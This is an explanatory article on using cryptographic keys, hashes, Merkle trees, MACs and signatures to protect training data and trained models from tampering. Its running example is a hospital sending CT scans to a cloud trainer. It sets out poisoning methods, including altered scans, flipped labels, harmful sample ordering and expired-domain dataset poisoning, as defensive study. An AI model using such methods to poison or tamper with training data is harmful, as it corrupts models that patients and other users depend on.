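# Key-sharing protocols for protecting training samples and training results against tampering

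## What can be altered on the way from a sample to a trained model?

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from samples. A sample is usually an input with a label, such as a chest scan labelled "malignant", and training makes many small adjustments to the model to bring its answers closer to the labels. Anyone who can alter the samples, the order in which training uses them, or the trained model file can change what the model does without breaking into the machine that runs it. Cryptographers have had tools for detecting such alterations for decades. Most rely on a secret key, a number that some parties know and the adversary does not, and how much protection they give depends largely on who holds the key.

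A hospital might want a model to spot lung cancer on CT scans. It has the scans and the radiologists' labels but not the computing power, so it sends both to a cloud company, which trains a model and returns it. The hospital wants to know whether the company trained on the scans exactly as it sent them, and whether the returned model is the one that training on those scans produces.

### The route of one labelled scan

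A scan starts at the scanner's workstation, which sends it over the hospital network to a picture archive. A radiologist opens it there and records a finding. Later somebody exports the images and a file of labels, and both travel to the company's storage. The company resizes and normalises the images, groups them into batches, computes an update to the model from each batch, saves intermediate copies of the model (checkpoints) and releases the last one. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) lists much the same steps for machine learning in general, from data ingestion and batching to checkpointing and deployment.

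The first leg can be poorly protected. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, tested it in a working hospital, with the hospital's permission. They waited one night until the cleaning staff opened the doors, then took 30 seconds to hide a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card, between the CT scanner's workstation and the archive network. When they scanned a medical dummy, its images crossed the network twice in readable form, although one of the two connections nominally used encryption. In a separate test, they used a neural network to add tumours to real scans or remove them, and gave three radiologists a mix of 70 altered and 30 authentic scans. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added tumours and declared 94% of those with removed tumours healthy. Once they knew about the attack, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the first group and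 87% of the second.

That study was about diagnosis, but training sets come from the same archives. If an attacker removes a tumour from a scan after the radiologist has labelled it, the training set gains an image of healthy lungs labelled "malignant". If the tumour is removed before the radiologist looks, the label at least matches the altered image.

Labels are an easier target than images, since a label is often one word in a spreadsheet. Dahme (2026), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, trained a small network to recognise vehicles from about 9,600 street recordings and changed 48 labels from "truck" to "car". The model then classified 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars. Its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as without the attack. Trucks make up about 3% of the recordings, so misclassifying all of them would lower accuracy by at most about three points. A hospital that checks only overall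 accuracy could similarly miss that its model fails to detect a rare cancer. The training set held only about 182 trucks, so the attack relabelled roughly a quarter of them, and a class with thousands of examples would presumably require more changes.

### When only the order changes

*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) shows that an attacker can damage a model during batching by changing only the order of the training samples, without editing them. The attacker sits in the software that feeds data to the training run. It trains a small model alongside the victim's, uses it to rank samples by how badly it predicts them, and serves them in a harmful order, such as easiest to hardest. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, rearranging individual images cut test accuracy from 90.5% to 26.1%. The model reached that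 26.1% during the first pass through the data, while the attacker was still only collecting samples; afterwards it did little better than guessing. Rearranging whole batches without changing their contents did less damage, leaving accuracy between 78% and 80%, and made almost no difference on a news-classification task.

The effect follows from the mathematics of training. Write θ for the model's parameters, η for the step size, and ∇Lⱼ for the gradient of the error on batch j, the direction in which that error grows fastest. After one pass through all the batches the parameters are approximately

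θ − η Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ(θ) + η² Σⱼ Σₖ<ⱼ Hⱼ(θ) ∇Lₖ(θ)

where Hⱼ is the matrix of second derivatives for batch j. The first sum comes out the same in any order. The second pairs each batch with the batches before it, so it changes when the order does. Under random shuffling these terms largely cancel out, and an attacker arranges them so that they add up.

The effect of sample order varies enormously with the set-up. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained the same network on the same arithmetic examples and reached 99.5% test accuracy with two fixed orders, but 0.30% with ordinary shuffling. This was a toy problem, chosen because order has a strong effect on it. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave an attacker control over only the first 100 of 60,000 handwritten digits. Accuracy after five passes dropped from 95.9% to 95.0%, but this was a single run and so small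 a drop could be chance. Shumailov and colleagues' work remains the better guide to the danger, because their attacker controlled the order throughout training, as a dishonest trainer would.

An adversary can also tamper with what is sent back to the hospital by swapping the trained model for another, returning last year's version, or editing the accuracy figure that comes with it. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) argue that such substitutions succeed because machine-learning systems load datasets and models from other parties without verifying where they came from. Their system checks signatures while the data moves into the graphics processor.

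### Where the adversary stands

The same alteration calls for different defences depending on who makes it.

An adversary on the network or in storage can read and change the data passing through but holds no keys. Examples include the hidden Raspberry Pi, a compromised disk, and a file system that returns samples in a different order from the one requested. Classical cryptography was designed to stop this kind of adversary, which is the easiest to defeat.

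A data contributor is a legitimate participant with a key, so it can correctly authenticate whatever data it chooses to send. If the hospital pools its scans with five others, each of the six can do this. Patients can also be contributors. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a patient who uploads a health record as a PDF to a company that is training a diagnostic model. The company cannot tell whether the record came from the patient's hospital or whether the patient edited or invented it.

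The cloud company does the training, so it needs the samples in readable form unless the parties use cryptography that requires a lot of computation. It can drop some samples, repeat others, or skip half the training steps and invoice for all of them. Even a company with no malicious intent could do this to save on computing costs.

Last, the person tampering with the samples may work at the data source. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) lists hospital staff whose ordinary work lets them insert samples: radiology technicians, pathology staff, people who keep the electronic records, data analysts and research coordinators. The paper's attack scenarios are hypothetical, but these staff already have the access they would need.

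### Five kinds of tampering, and source poisoning

Tampering means altering samples or results after their source has released them. It comes in five kinds. Suppose the hospital sends five labelled scans, numbered 1 to 5.

| Kind of tampering | What arrives | Is every scan that arrives genuine? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | yes |
| changing | 1, 2, 3*, 4, 5 (scan 3 has a new label) | no |
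| inserting | 1, 2, X, 3, 4, 5 | no |
| dropping | 1, 2, 4, 5 | yes |
| reordering | 4, 1, 5, 2, 3 | yes |
| replaying | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 2 | yes |

The last column shows why these alterations are listed separately. A check that looks at each scan by itself catches changing and inserting but misses the other three. To catch those, the check must also cover the number of scans, the position of each one, and the delivery it belongs to. A replayed scan may also come from an earlier delivery, for instance one that the hospital has since withdrawn because its label was wrong. A check made when the scans reach the company covers only the order of delivery. Training normally reshuffles the samples, so the order that matters is the one in which the training run uses them, and Shumailov and colleagues placed their attacker at this stage. Some of their attacks also repeated samples or left them out,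 which amounts to replaying and dropping inside the trainer's own machine.

Unlike later tampering, source poisoning puts a harmful sample in the data before anyone authenticates it. Every later check then correctly confirms that the data hasn't changed since authentication. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) suggests that very few such samples may be enough.

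A fingerprint of a training sample exposes later changes to the sample, but not harmful content already in it. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency published with the FBI and other agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, describes an attack of each kind on public web data. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and some of those addresses have expired. Whoever buys an expired domain can replace the pictures behind it, and buying enough domains to affect one dataset meaningfully could cost as little as $60. A fingerprint of each picture, recorded when the curator made the list, exposes this tampering. The second attack exploits the fact that Wikipedia publishes copies of itself at known times. An attacker can make harmful edits just before a copy is due, leaving editors too little time to undo them. The edits become part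 of the official copy, so a fingerprint of that copy includes them and doesn't reveal that anything is wrong.

### Fingerprints without a key

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length fingerprint called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes. Changing one pixel of a scan gives an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same hash. Computing a hash requires no key, so an adversary can do it too. A hash sent alongside the scan therefore protects only against accidental changes, because an adversary who alters the scan can replace the hash as well. The hospital has to send the hash by a route the adversary cannot alter, or protect it with a key.

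A trivial change to a text changes its hash completely, even when the meaning stays the same. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) counts this as a main drawback of cryptographic methods. When the company resizes a scan for training, the hospital's hash no longer matches. Someone then has to hash the new version and document the step, in line with NSA guidance to store each lasting modification as a new entry.

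A commitment is a short value that fixes some data and lets the owner reveal it later. It has to be binding, so that the owner cannot reveal different data, and hiding, so that nobody can learn the data from it before then. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) builds one in the usual way, by hashing the data together with a random number. The random number prevents guessing when the data has few possible values. If the hospital published the bare hash of the label "malignant", anyone could hash both labels and see which one matched.

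With a million scans, the hospital would rather not publish a million hashes. A Merkle tree, or hash tree, reduces them to one. For four scans it works as follows:

1. Hash each scan with its label, giving h1, h2, h3 and h4.
2. Hash these in pairs: h12 from h1 and h2 together, h34 from h3 and h4.
3. Hash h12 and h34 together. The result is the Merkle root, and it commits to all four scans in their order.

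To prove that scan 3 belongs to the set, the hospital shows the scan, its label and two hashes, h4 and h12. The checker computes h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines h34 with h12, and compares the result with the root. Doubling the number of scans adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for about a million scans (2^20) needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

Dahme includes the sample's identifier, its label, the original recording and the processed version in each bottom hash. A tree over the images alone would have missed all 48 changed labels. The root also needs protection, because an adversary who can replace it can build a new tree underneath. Berghoff (2020), of Germany's federal office for information security, insists in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* that the owner sign the root.

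### Tags, signatures and key agreement

A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short tag computed from a message and a secret key. The hospital sends the tag with the scan, and the company uses the same key to recompute the tag and check that it matches. Without the key, an adversary cannot feasibly produce a valid tag for an altered scan, even after seeing many valid tags for other scans. However, anyone with the key can both check and make tags, so the hospital cannot use a tag to prove to a court that the company, rather than the hospital itself, produced a certain file.

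A digital signature uses two keys instead of one shared key. The signer keeps the private key and publishes the matching public key, which anyone can use to check signatures but not to make them. The hospital could sign its Merkle root once, and the company, a regulator and a rival hospital could all verify the signature. They must first be sure that the public key belongs to the hospital, which a certificate authority usually confirms.

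Key agreement lets two parties who have never met agree on a secret over a line that others can read. The oldest method, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976, uses remainders. In an example with small numbers, both sides publicly agree on the base 5 and the modulus 23.

- The hospital secretly picks 3 and sends 5³, which leaves remainder 10 on division by 23.
- The company secretly picks 4 and sends 5⁴, which leaves remainder 4.
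- The hospital raises the 4 it received to its own secret power: 4³ leaves 18.
- The company does the same with the 10: 10⁴ also leaves 18.

Both now have the number 18, and an eavesdropper has seen only 10 and 4. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, today's computers cannot feasibly work out the secrets from what the eavesdropper has seen. The method does not protect against someone who sits between the two sides and runs a separate exchange with each, so the parties sign what they send.

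Signatures and key agreement rely on mathematical problems that people believe to be hard, and AI has recently raised doubts about some of them. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a theoretical weakness in newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption* reports that the result affects two US government-backed standards, and that a review group of 21 cryptographers judged it to fall far short of breaking them. Metz's *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* reports that rumours in late November that an AI company had broken RSA, one of the most widely used public-key systems, were false. Hashes and MACs do not depend on the same problems, so a hospital that hands over a MAC key in person on a memory stick does not rely on RSA or its successors.

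### Splitting a secret

Secret sharing splits a value into pieces, called shares, so that only a large enough group can reconstruct it. Additive sharing, the simplest form, requires every share. Splitting 42 among three parties, using remainders modulo 101, means drawing two random numbers, say 77 and 30, and choosing a third that makes the sum leave a remainder of 42. The third share is 36, because 77 + 30 + 36 = 143 = 101 + 42. Anyone who holds only two shares knows nothing about the secret, because the missing share could be any number from 0 to 100 and each would give a different secret.

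If one party loses its share, the secret is gone. Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme avoids this by using points on a curve as shares. For example, to let any two of three parties recover 42, the shares can come from the line 42 + 33x, again modulo 101, where the slope 33 is chosen at random. The parties receive the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 75, 7 and 40. Any two points determine the line, and its value at zero is the secret. From 75 and 7, for instance, the slope is 7 − 75 = −68, which equals 33 modulo 101, and 75 − 33 = 42. One point alone doesn't narrow down the secret, because a line through it can have any value at zero. Requiring three parties takes a parabola, four a cubic, and so on.

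Neither scheme detects a false share. If the holder of 36 reports 37, the three shares add up to 43 instead of 42, and nothing about 43 shows that it is wrong. A protocol that computes on shares needs extra data to detect cheating, usually a share of a MAC tag alongside each share of a value. The pair is called an authenticated share.

### Three ways of holding a key

Writers use "key-sharing" to mean either that each party holds the whole key or, as in secret sharing, that no party does. The phrase is also not a standard name for protecting training data, so it helps to name each arrangement separately.

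With a **common key**, the sender and the checker know the same secret. In *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (2018), for example, several participants encrypt and tag their training data, then give their keys to an enclave, a sealed region of a processor that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. The enclave checks the tags before it decrypts anything, and a batch that fails was changed on the way. A common key protects against an adversary on the network, but not against the party at the other end, who also holds the key. If the cloud company has the key, it can drop half the scans after checking them and still return a model with a valid tag.

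A **divided key** exists only as shares. Suppose the hospital, the cloud company and a university each hold one share of a MAC key and compute on shares of the scans. No party can forge a tag alone, because none of them knows the key. This replaces trust in a single party with the assumption that the parties will not all collude or, in some designs, that most of them are honest. The parties must constantly exchange data to do this.

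The party that verifies keeps a **checker-held key** and may release it later or only on certain conditions. The secret need not be a literal key. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a trusted region of the processor recomputes only some of the training steps, and the choice of steps is hidden from the graphics processor that does most of the work. A worker that cheats often will probably have at least one bad step checked. Berghoff likewise requires that the trainer not know in advance which stretches of training an outside auditor will repeat, since a trainer that knew could cheat safely in all the others. This is the arrangement that guards most directly against a cheating trainer, and it fails if the secret leaks early.

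### When a check fails, and when it passes

If a tag does not match, the company knows that the scan differs from the one the hospital tagged, but not who changed it or whether a faulty disk did. If six hospitals and the company all share one key, any of the seven could have inserted a scan with a valid tag. Separate keys or signatures narrow down the possible sources. Tracing a change is harder in federated learning, where each hospital trains on its own scans and sends only model updates. Abtahi and colleagues argue that this arrangement obscures the source of an attack because the participants cannot inspect each other's data. They estimate that poisoning usually takes 6 to 12 months to discover, though this figure does not come from a count of incidents.

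Recovery is a separate problem. Most protocols abort when a check fails, releasing no result. NSA recommends stopping the training run and auditing everything if the training database fails its certificate check. Aborting keeps a bad model out of the clinic, but it also makes sabotage easy, since an adversary can prevent any model from being produced by flipping one bit per delivery. To carry on, the hospital needs a clean copy of the scans and a way to find the damaged ones. Merkle trees help with the search, because comparing the two trees from the root down and following only the branches that differ locates the bad scan without comparing all million. If the model has already been trained on that scan, the company has to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

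Data can have integrity or secrecy without having both. A signed public dataset has integrity but no secrecy. Encryption alone may hide a scan without protecting it from tampering. In some common methods, flipping one bit of the encrypted file flips the same bit of the decrypted file, so an adversary who knows where the label is stored can change a 0 to a 1 without reading it. Mirsky and colleagues found that hospital security policies mostly address who may see the data and neglect whether somebody has altered it.

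Integrity also does not make a label true. If a radiologist mistakes a scar for a tumour, the hospital's tag preserves the wrong label. For the patient with the PDF, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* proposes a cryptographic relay that proves the record came through the hospital's own web portal, but the relay does not check whether the diagnosis is correct. Berghoff states that his method confirms which data the trainer used and leaves the search for malicious samples to other methods.

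## How does a key held by source and trainer expose an altered sample?

When the hospital and the cloud company share a key, an adversary on the line sees each scan and its tag but not the key, so the protection depends on how hard it is to work out a valid tag for a different scan. For one simple kind of tag, we can prove the exact probability that the adversary succeeds using only school algebra.

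### A tag for a single message

Take a prime number p and write the sample as a number x between 0 and p − 1. The key consists of two random numbers from the same range, α and β. The tag is

t = αx + β mod p

where "mod p" means the remainder on division by p. With p = 101, α = 17, β = 40 and the sample x = 20, the sum is 17 × 20 + 40 = 380, which leaves 77. The hospital sends the pair (20, 77).

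The adversary wants the company to accept a different sample x′ and has to supply a tag t′ for it. From the pair on the line it knows that 20α + β leaves 77. But every α from 0 to 100 fits that equation with exactly one β, so 101 keys are still possible, all equally likely. The company accepts the forgery only if αx′ + β = t′. Subtracting the equation for the genuine pair, αx + β = t, gives

α(x′ − x) = t′ − t mod p

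Since x′ differs from x, the number x′ − x is not zero, and modulo a prime one can divide by anything except zero. Exactly one α therefore satisfies the equation. The adversary has in effect bet on one value out of p with no information about which is right, so the forgery succeeds with probability 1/p. To pass off 21 as the sample, for example, it would need the tag 77 + α, and α could be anything. (The right tag is 94.)

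This proof holds however much computing power the adversary has, so a faster machine or better algorithm would not help. A 1 in 101 chance of success is far too high, but with p near 2^128 the chance falls to about 1 in 3 × 10^38. Each rejected attempt rules out one value of α, so k attempts succeed with probability k/p, which is still negligible for any number of attempts the company would tolerate.

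The guarantee covers one message per key. Suppose the hospital tags a second sample, x = 25, with the same key: 17 × 25 + 40 = 465, which leaves 61. The adversary now has two equations, 20α + β = 77 and 25α + β = 61, and subtracting one from the other removes β:

5α = 61 − 77 = −16 mod 101

Dividing by 5 modulo 101 is the same as multiplying by 81, because 5 × 81 = 405, which is 1 modulo 101. So α = −16 × 81 = −1296, which is 17 modulo 101, and β = 77 − 340 = −263, which is 40. The adversary now has the whole key and can compute a valid tag for any sample.

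Using a fresh β for every message fixes this, and α can stay the same. Each tag is then αx plus a new random number, so all p possible tags are equally likely whatever α is, and even a long series of tags reveals nothing about α. However, a million scans would need a million secret values of β, which is a lot of key to exchange. In practice, the source and trainer both generate each β by encrypting a serial number, called a nonce, under a shared secret key. The scheme is then only as strong as the cipher, so it no longer has an unconditional proof of security.

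A scan is also much too long to fit into one number. The usual solution cuts it into blocks x₁ to xₙ and multiplies them by powers of α:

t = x₁αⁿ + x₂αⁿ⁻¹ + … + xₙα + β mod p

If the adversary changes some of the blocks, its forgery works only if α is a root of a certain polynomial of degree at most n. That polynomial has at most n roots, so the chance of success is at most n/p. A CT slice of 512 × 512 pixels, at two bytes per pixel, fills 32,768 blocks of 16 bytes. With p near 2^128, the adversary's chance is at most about 1 in 10^34.

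### AES-GCM, HMAC and the speed of loading data

AES-GCM, which protects much of the traffic on the web, uses the same method with slightly different arithmetic. It encrypts the data with the cipher AES, evaluates a polynomial over the encrypted blocks at a secret point, and adds an encrypted nonce, which serves as β. The same method without encrypting the data is called GMAC. Reusing a nonce lets the adversary subtract the tags and solve for the secret point, just as reusing β did in the small example. Numbering the messages with a counter avoids this, provided the counter does not reset when the machine restarts.

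HMAC builds a tag from an ordinary hash function H. It derives two keys, K₁ and K₂, from the shared key and computes H(K₂, H(K₁, message)). The outer hash is needed because, with SHA-256, anyone holding H(K₁, message) can resume the computation and obtain a valid inner hash for the same message with extra data appended. HMAC needs no nonce, which removes a common source of mistakes, and one key can protect a very large number of messages.

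Checking samples with these methods takes time. *Evaluation of Security-Induced Latency on 5G RAN Interfaces and User Plane Communication* (2026) measured their speed on mobile-network equipment. GMAC reached 7.4 gigabytes per second and AES-GCM between 6 and 6.5, while an older combination of AES encryption with HMAC never exceeded 1. That last figure includes the encryption, so HMAC alone must be faster. Implementation matters as much as the method. *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (2026), which describes a design for small businesses, reached only about 500 megabytes per second with AES-GCM on its server. Checking a million CT slices, or some 524 gigabytes, would take about a minute and a half at 6 gigabytes per second and seventeen and a half minutes at 500 megabytes per second. Both times are short compared with a training run of several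 days.

The time authentication takes looks more significant when compared with data loading, which often leaves an expensive graphics processor idle. The best evidence here is Gan and Ghodsi's system Sentry, which checks signatures as data enters the graphics processor, although it computes hashes where a common-key design would compute MACs. They timed the whole loading pipeline, in batches of 32 samples, on a set of small images and a set of short texts. Authentication took 41% of the pipeline's time for images and 76% for texts when the main processor did the checking, and 13% and 5% when the graphics processor did it. Authentication can still add considerable time on a graphics processor. When *A High-Throughput AES-GCM Implementation on GPUs for Secure, Policy-Based Access* (2026) compared AES-GCM with unauthenticated encryption of astronomical catalogues, the authenticated version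 took between 1.72 and 4.89 times as long, depending on the graphics processor.

### What goes into the tag

Even a perfect MAC, if computed over the image alone, would let an adversary swap the labels of two scans undetected, since neither image has changed. The tag protects only the bytes used to compute it, so the hospital has to decide which bytes to include. To cover the kinds of tampering in the first section, it needs to include the following.

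| Left out of the tag | What an adversary can then do without forging anything |
|---|---|
| label | turn "malignant" into "benign", or swap two labels |
| position in the delivery | reorder the scans, or send scan 2 again in place of scan 3 |
| total number of scans | cut off the end of the delivery |
| dataset name and version | replay scans from a delivery the hospital has withdrawn |

The fields also need fixed lengths or separators. If the hospital joins the position and label code directly, position 1 with code 12 and position 11 with code 2 both give "112", so the same tag is valid for both.

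These fields help only if the company checks them. It must keep a list of the positions it has received, refuse duplicates, and hold back the delivery until the count is complete. It must also know which version is current, because an outdated delivery still carries valid tags. Only the company's own record or a message from the hospital can show that version 7 has replaced version 6.

None of this protects the shuffled order in which training uses the scans, which is what the attacker in Shumailov and colleagues' work changes. To detect reordering by an adversary in the storage system, the source and trainer can agree on a secret random seed along with the key and derive the shuffled order for each pass from it. The training program can then compute that step 4,000 uses scan 31,872, and check that the tag on the returned scan is valid for that position. A company that wants to use a harmful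 order can still ignore the seed.

The company also tags the model it returns. The tag covers the model file, the dataset version and the training run number, so nobody intercepting the connection can substitute last year's model. This tag should use a different key from the one for scans. If both directions used the same key, an adversary could send the hospital's own messages back to it, and their tags would pass the hospital's check.

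### Agreeing on the key

The two sides could share a key on a memory stick, but most will agree on one over the network using the Diffie-Hellman method. The numbers from the earlier example show how this method fails against someone who can replace messages. With base 5 and modulus 23, the hospital's secret was 3 and it sent 10, while the company's secret was 4 and it sent 4. Suppose an adversary between them has its own secret, 6. It holds back both messages and sends each side the remainder of 5⁶ divided by 23, which is 8.

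- The hospital computes 8³, which leaves 6. The adversary gets the same 6 from 10⁶.
- The company computes 8⁴, which leaves 2. The adversary gets the same 2 from 4⁶.

The hospital and the company now each share a different key with the adversary, and neither can tell. The adversary accepts each scan under the hospital's key, changes the label, and tags the result under the company's key, so every check at the company succeeds.

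To prevent this, each side signs the exchange, and the signature should cover both numbers. If the hospital signed only its own number, an adversary who had learned an old secret could replay the old signed message and impersonate the hospital. TLS, the protocol behind secure web addresses, handles this. Joint guidance from NSA and its partners, also published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), recommends TLS for AI data in transit. In ordinary web use only the server proves its identity, so the company should also require a certificate from the hospital.

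TLS, however, protects data only in transit, and the receiver discards its tags once the data arrives. If somebody later edits the label file on the company's disk, no TLS tag is left to expose the change. The hospital therefore needs tags or hashes that are sent with the scans and stored with them.

Both sides can derive as many separate keys as they need by hashing the number they agreed on with a description of each key's purpose, such as "scans, version 7" or "models, hospital-bound". This makes it easy to replace keys regularly. The sides run a fresh exchange for each delivery, write an identifier for the key next to each tag, and stop accepting the old key after a set date. A thief who steals the key for the March delivery can forge scans for March but not for April, because the April key comes from a fresh exchange. If it were just a hash of the March key, the thief could compute it.

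The stolen March key remains dangerous as long as the company still uses it to recheck archived scans. Before retiring a key, the company can verify the archive one last time and tag it again under the new key. But if the key was stolen before that last check, forged scans may pass it, and the company needs a fresh copy from the hospital or some record that does not depend on the key.

### Either holder can forge

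Suppose the finished model misses small tumours, and the hospital finds that 48 scans labelled "malignant" in its own records are labelled "benign" in the company's archive. The company produces valid tags for the "benign" labels. The hospital replies that the company must have altered the labels and tagged them itself. A judge can use the key to confirm that the tags are correct, but can't tell who computed them, because both sides had the key. In the small example, the pair (25, 61) would be the same whichever side computed it.

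Giving a regulator the key as well would only add a third possible forger. Releasing the key only to attested hardware, or splitting it so that nobody holds all of it, can restrict the company's access, but those are different arrangements with their own drawbacks.

A digital signature would settle the dispute. The hospital needs signatures if it may later have to prove to an outsider what it sent, if it doesn't know in advance who will do the checking, or if the data is public. If the two parties trust each other and worry only about the network, a MAC is enough, and it takes less computation and has a much shorter tag than a signature.

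Signature size matters more than signing speed. Signing takes well under a millisecond in the small-business design, and *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* identifies the length of keys and signatures as the main overhead. ML-DSA-65, a US standard intended to resist quantum computers, produces signatures of 3,309 bytes. A million of them would add 3.3 gigabytes to the delivery, compared with 32 megabytes for HMAC tags. Signing only the Merkle root avoids the choice between signatures and HMAC tags, because a single signature then gives every scan the same evidence value as signing it individually.

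The joint guidance recommends quantum-resistant signatures for training data, and recommends that whoever revises a dataset personally sign the revision. Dahme explains that quantum computers are already a concern because a model's records may need to remain trustworthy for a decade or more, and an adversary can collect signed records now and forge convincing alternatives once it has a quantum computer. The theoretical weakness that Anthropic announced in November 2026 is a reason to keep the signature scheme replaceable. The hashes in the tree don't depend on the scheme, so after replacing it the hospital would only have to re-sign one root, not the million scans.

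### Signed records for a whole pipeline

Stokes, England and Kane (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, took a Microsoft system for authenticating news pictures and video and adapted it to machine learning. They observed that training data circulates widely with hardly any authentication, "rarely more than an MD5 hash on a website" (MD5 is a hash function that cryptographers broke years ago). At the centre of their design is the manifest, a signed file that describes a dataset, a program or a model and lists its hashes. For the hospital it would work like this:

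1. The hospital hashes the scans and labels, writes the hashes into a manifest and signs it.
2. The suppliers of the training software do the same for their code.
3. The company verifies the signatures, recomputes every hash, and starts training only if they all match.
4. It hashes the finished model and signs a manifest for it, with pointers to the manifests of the data and the software.
5. The hospital checks the model file against its manifest and can follow the pointers back to its own scans.

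The manifests, or their hashes, also go into an append-only ledger, which fixes the order in which they appeared. The signer controls the clock, so a signature alone doesn't show when it was made.

The design can also recheck the data batch by batch during training, but Stokes and colleagues found this difficult in practice because engineers find the best batch size by experiment. The dataset's creator doesn't know the size beforehand and so has to supply a set of batch hashes for every size the engineers might try. A Merkle tree with one scan per leaf seems simpler, because any batch is then a set of leaves.

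Their threat model assumes that every computer's operating system, including the trainer's, is secure, as are the manifest service, the software tools and the certificate authorities. Under those assumptions, the scheme catches changes made in storage and in transit. But in step 4 the company signs a description of its own work, so it could skip some of the scans and still sign a manifest pointing to the full dataset. Stokes and colleagues built the system as a web service but published no timings for training data.

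Their paper contributed to an industry standard. C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, publishes a format for signed histories of photographs and videos, which it calls content credentials. In C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a dataset in a single file gets one credential with one hash. A dataset of many files gets a top-level credential listing the address and hash of each. Text and binary dataset files have no room for a credential, so it goes in a separate file alongside. According to the guidance, an attacker can poison a model by changing the split between training and test sets or the order in which training uses the data, and C2PA recommends separate credentials for each part. These help guard against a swapped test set, which would otherwise make a bad model look good, but a credential for the training order does not ensure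 that the trainer follows it.

One example in the guidance names SHA-1 as the hash for a model file, but in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. The name is probably a mistake, because the hash printed beside it is too long for SHA-1.

### Before training or during it

Dahme, who made a sound classifier miss nearly all trucks by changing 48 labels, proposes a pipeline in which each stage signs its output before the next stage reads it. The Merkle tree covers both the original and processed recordings, so it also exposes the paper's second attack, which stamps a small white square on the processed version and leaves the original untouched. The trainer verifies the tree's root before loading any data. When Dahme ran this check on a manifest with altered labels, the roots didn't match and the program stopped.

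Dahme counts a compromised annotation vendor among the possible attackers. The check will detect labels that the vendor changes after the tree is built, but labels that were already false on delivery will be signed along with everything else.

Checking samples before training avoids wasting computing time on bad data. But the trainer reads the files once to verify them and again, perhaps many times over several days, to train on them, and an adversary with access to the disk can change them in between. Sentry instead hashes the samples as they arrive in the graphics processor's memory, so the check covers the bytes that training uses.

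Sentry hashes each sample separately and adds up the hashes, so the sum stays the same when training shuffles the samples. A conventional hash of the whole stream would differ on every pass. Sentry keeps a running sum for each data provider and compares it at the end with the total that the provider signed. Going from 1 provider to 128 lengthened authentication by only 15%, and verifying all 128 signatures took 128 milliseconds.

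Because the comparison comes after the last batch, the model has already learned from an altered scan by the time the method detects it, and the company has to return to a checkpoint from before that pass. The sum ignores order, so it also cannot expose a harmful order. Gan and Ghodsi describe the hash of an image as covering its pixels, with the label stored next to it. Taken literally, this would let Dahme's attack through, so anyone adopting the system should include the label in the hash.

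Adding hashes together is also harder to secure than chaining them. An adversary who can invent thousands of replacement samples can search for a set whose hashes add up to the right total, and the defence is to make the hashes very long. Sentry's hashes are 64 bytes, while those in the 2019 Facebook design it follows are 2,048 bytes, so Sentry's speed may partly come from a smaller safety margin.

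A company could get most of both benefits from the Merkle tree by checking each scan against the signed root as it loads, so that an altered scan would never reach the model. With a million scans, each check adds about 20 short hashes, which take little computation compared with hashing the half-megabyte image itself.

Models are easier to handle than datasets, since nobody shuffles them. Hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on a conventional processor. Sentry's fastest method hashed models 11 to 269 times faster. The gain was smallest with SHA-256, for which conventional processors have special instructions.

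### Datasets that are lists of addresses

The hospital owns its scans and can tag them before they leave the building. Some image datasets consist only of web addresses and captions, so there is no comparable point at which to tag the images. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls the attack through expired domains split-view poisoning, because the curator saw one version of a picture and the trainer gets another.

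They calculated that the 60 dollars mentioned earlier would buy a year's control of at least 0.01% of the images in any of ten datasets, or about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. Older datasets are more vulnerable because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so on the day it was released, an attacker could already buy domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than 1,000 dollars in total.

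To see whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, answering each with "not found". In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They tested the effect of poisoning on their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, made the trained model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. They left the captions unchanged, as a real attacker would have to, and picked addresses whose captions suited the attack.

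A MAC doesn't help here because every downloader, including the attacker, would need the key and could then use it to forge tags. Publishing a hash of each picture stops the attack if the curator computed the hash before the domain changed hands and the download program checks it. After the researchers contacted the curators, six of the datasets published such hashes, and the most popular download program gained an option to verify them.

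Earlier hashes gave little protection. Two older collections of face photographs included them, but almost none of the download scripts in circulation checked them. LAION-5B came with hashes of the address and caption but not the picture, which is the reverse of the mistake in the table above.

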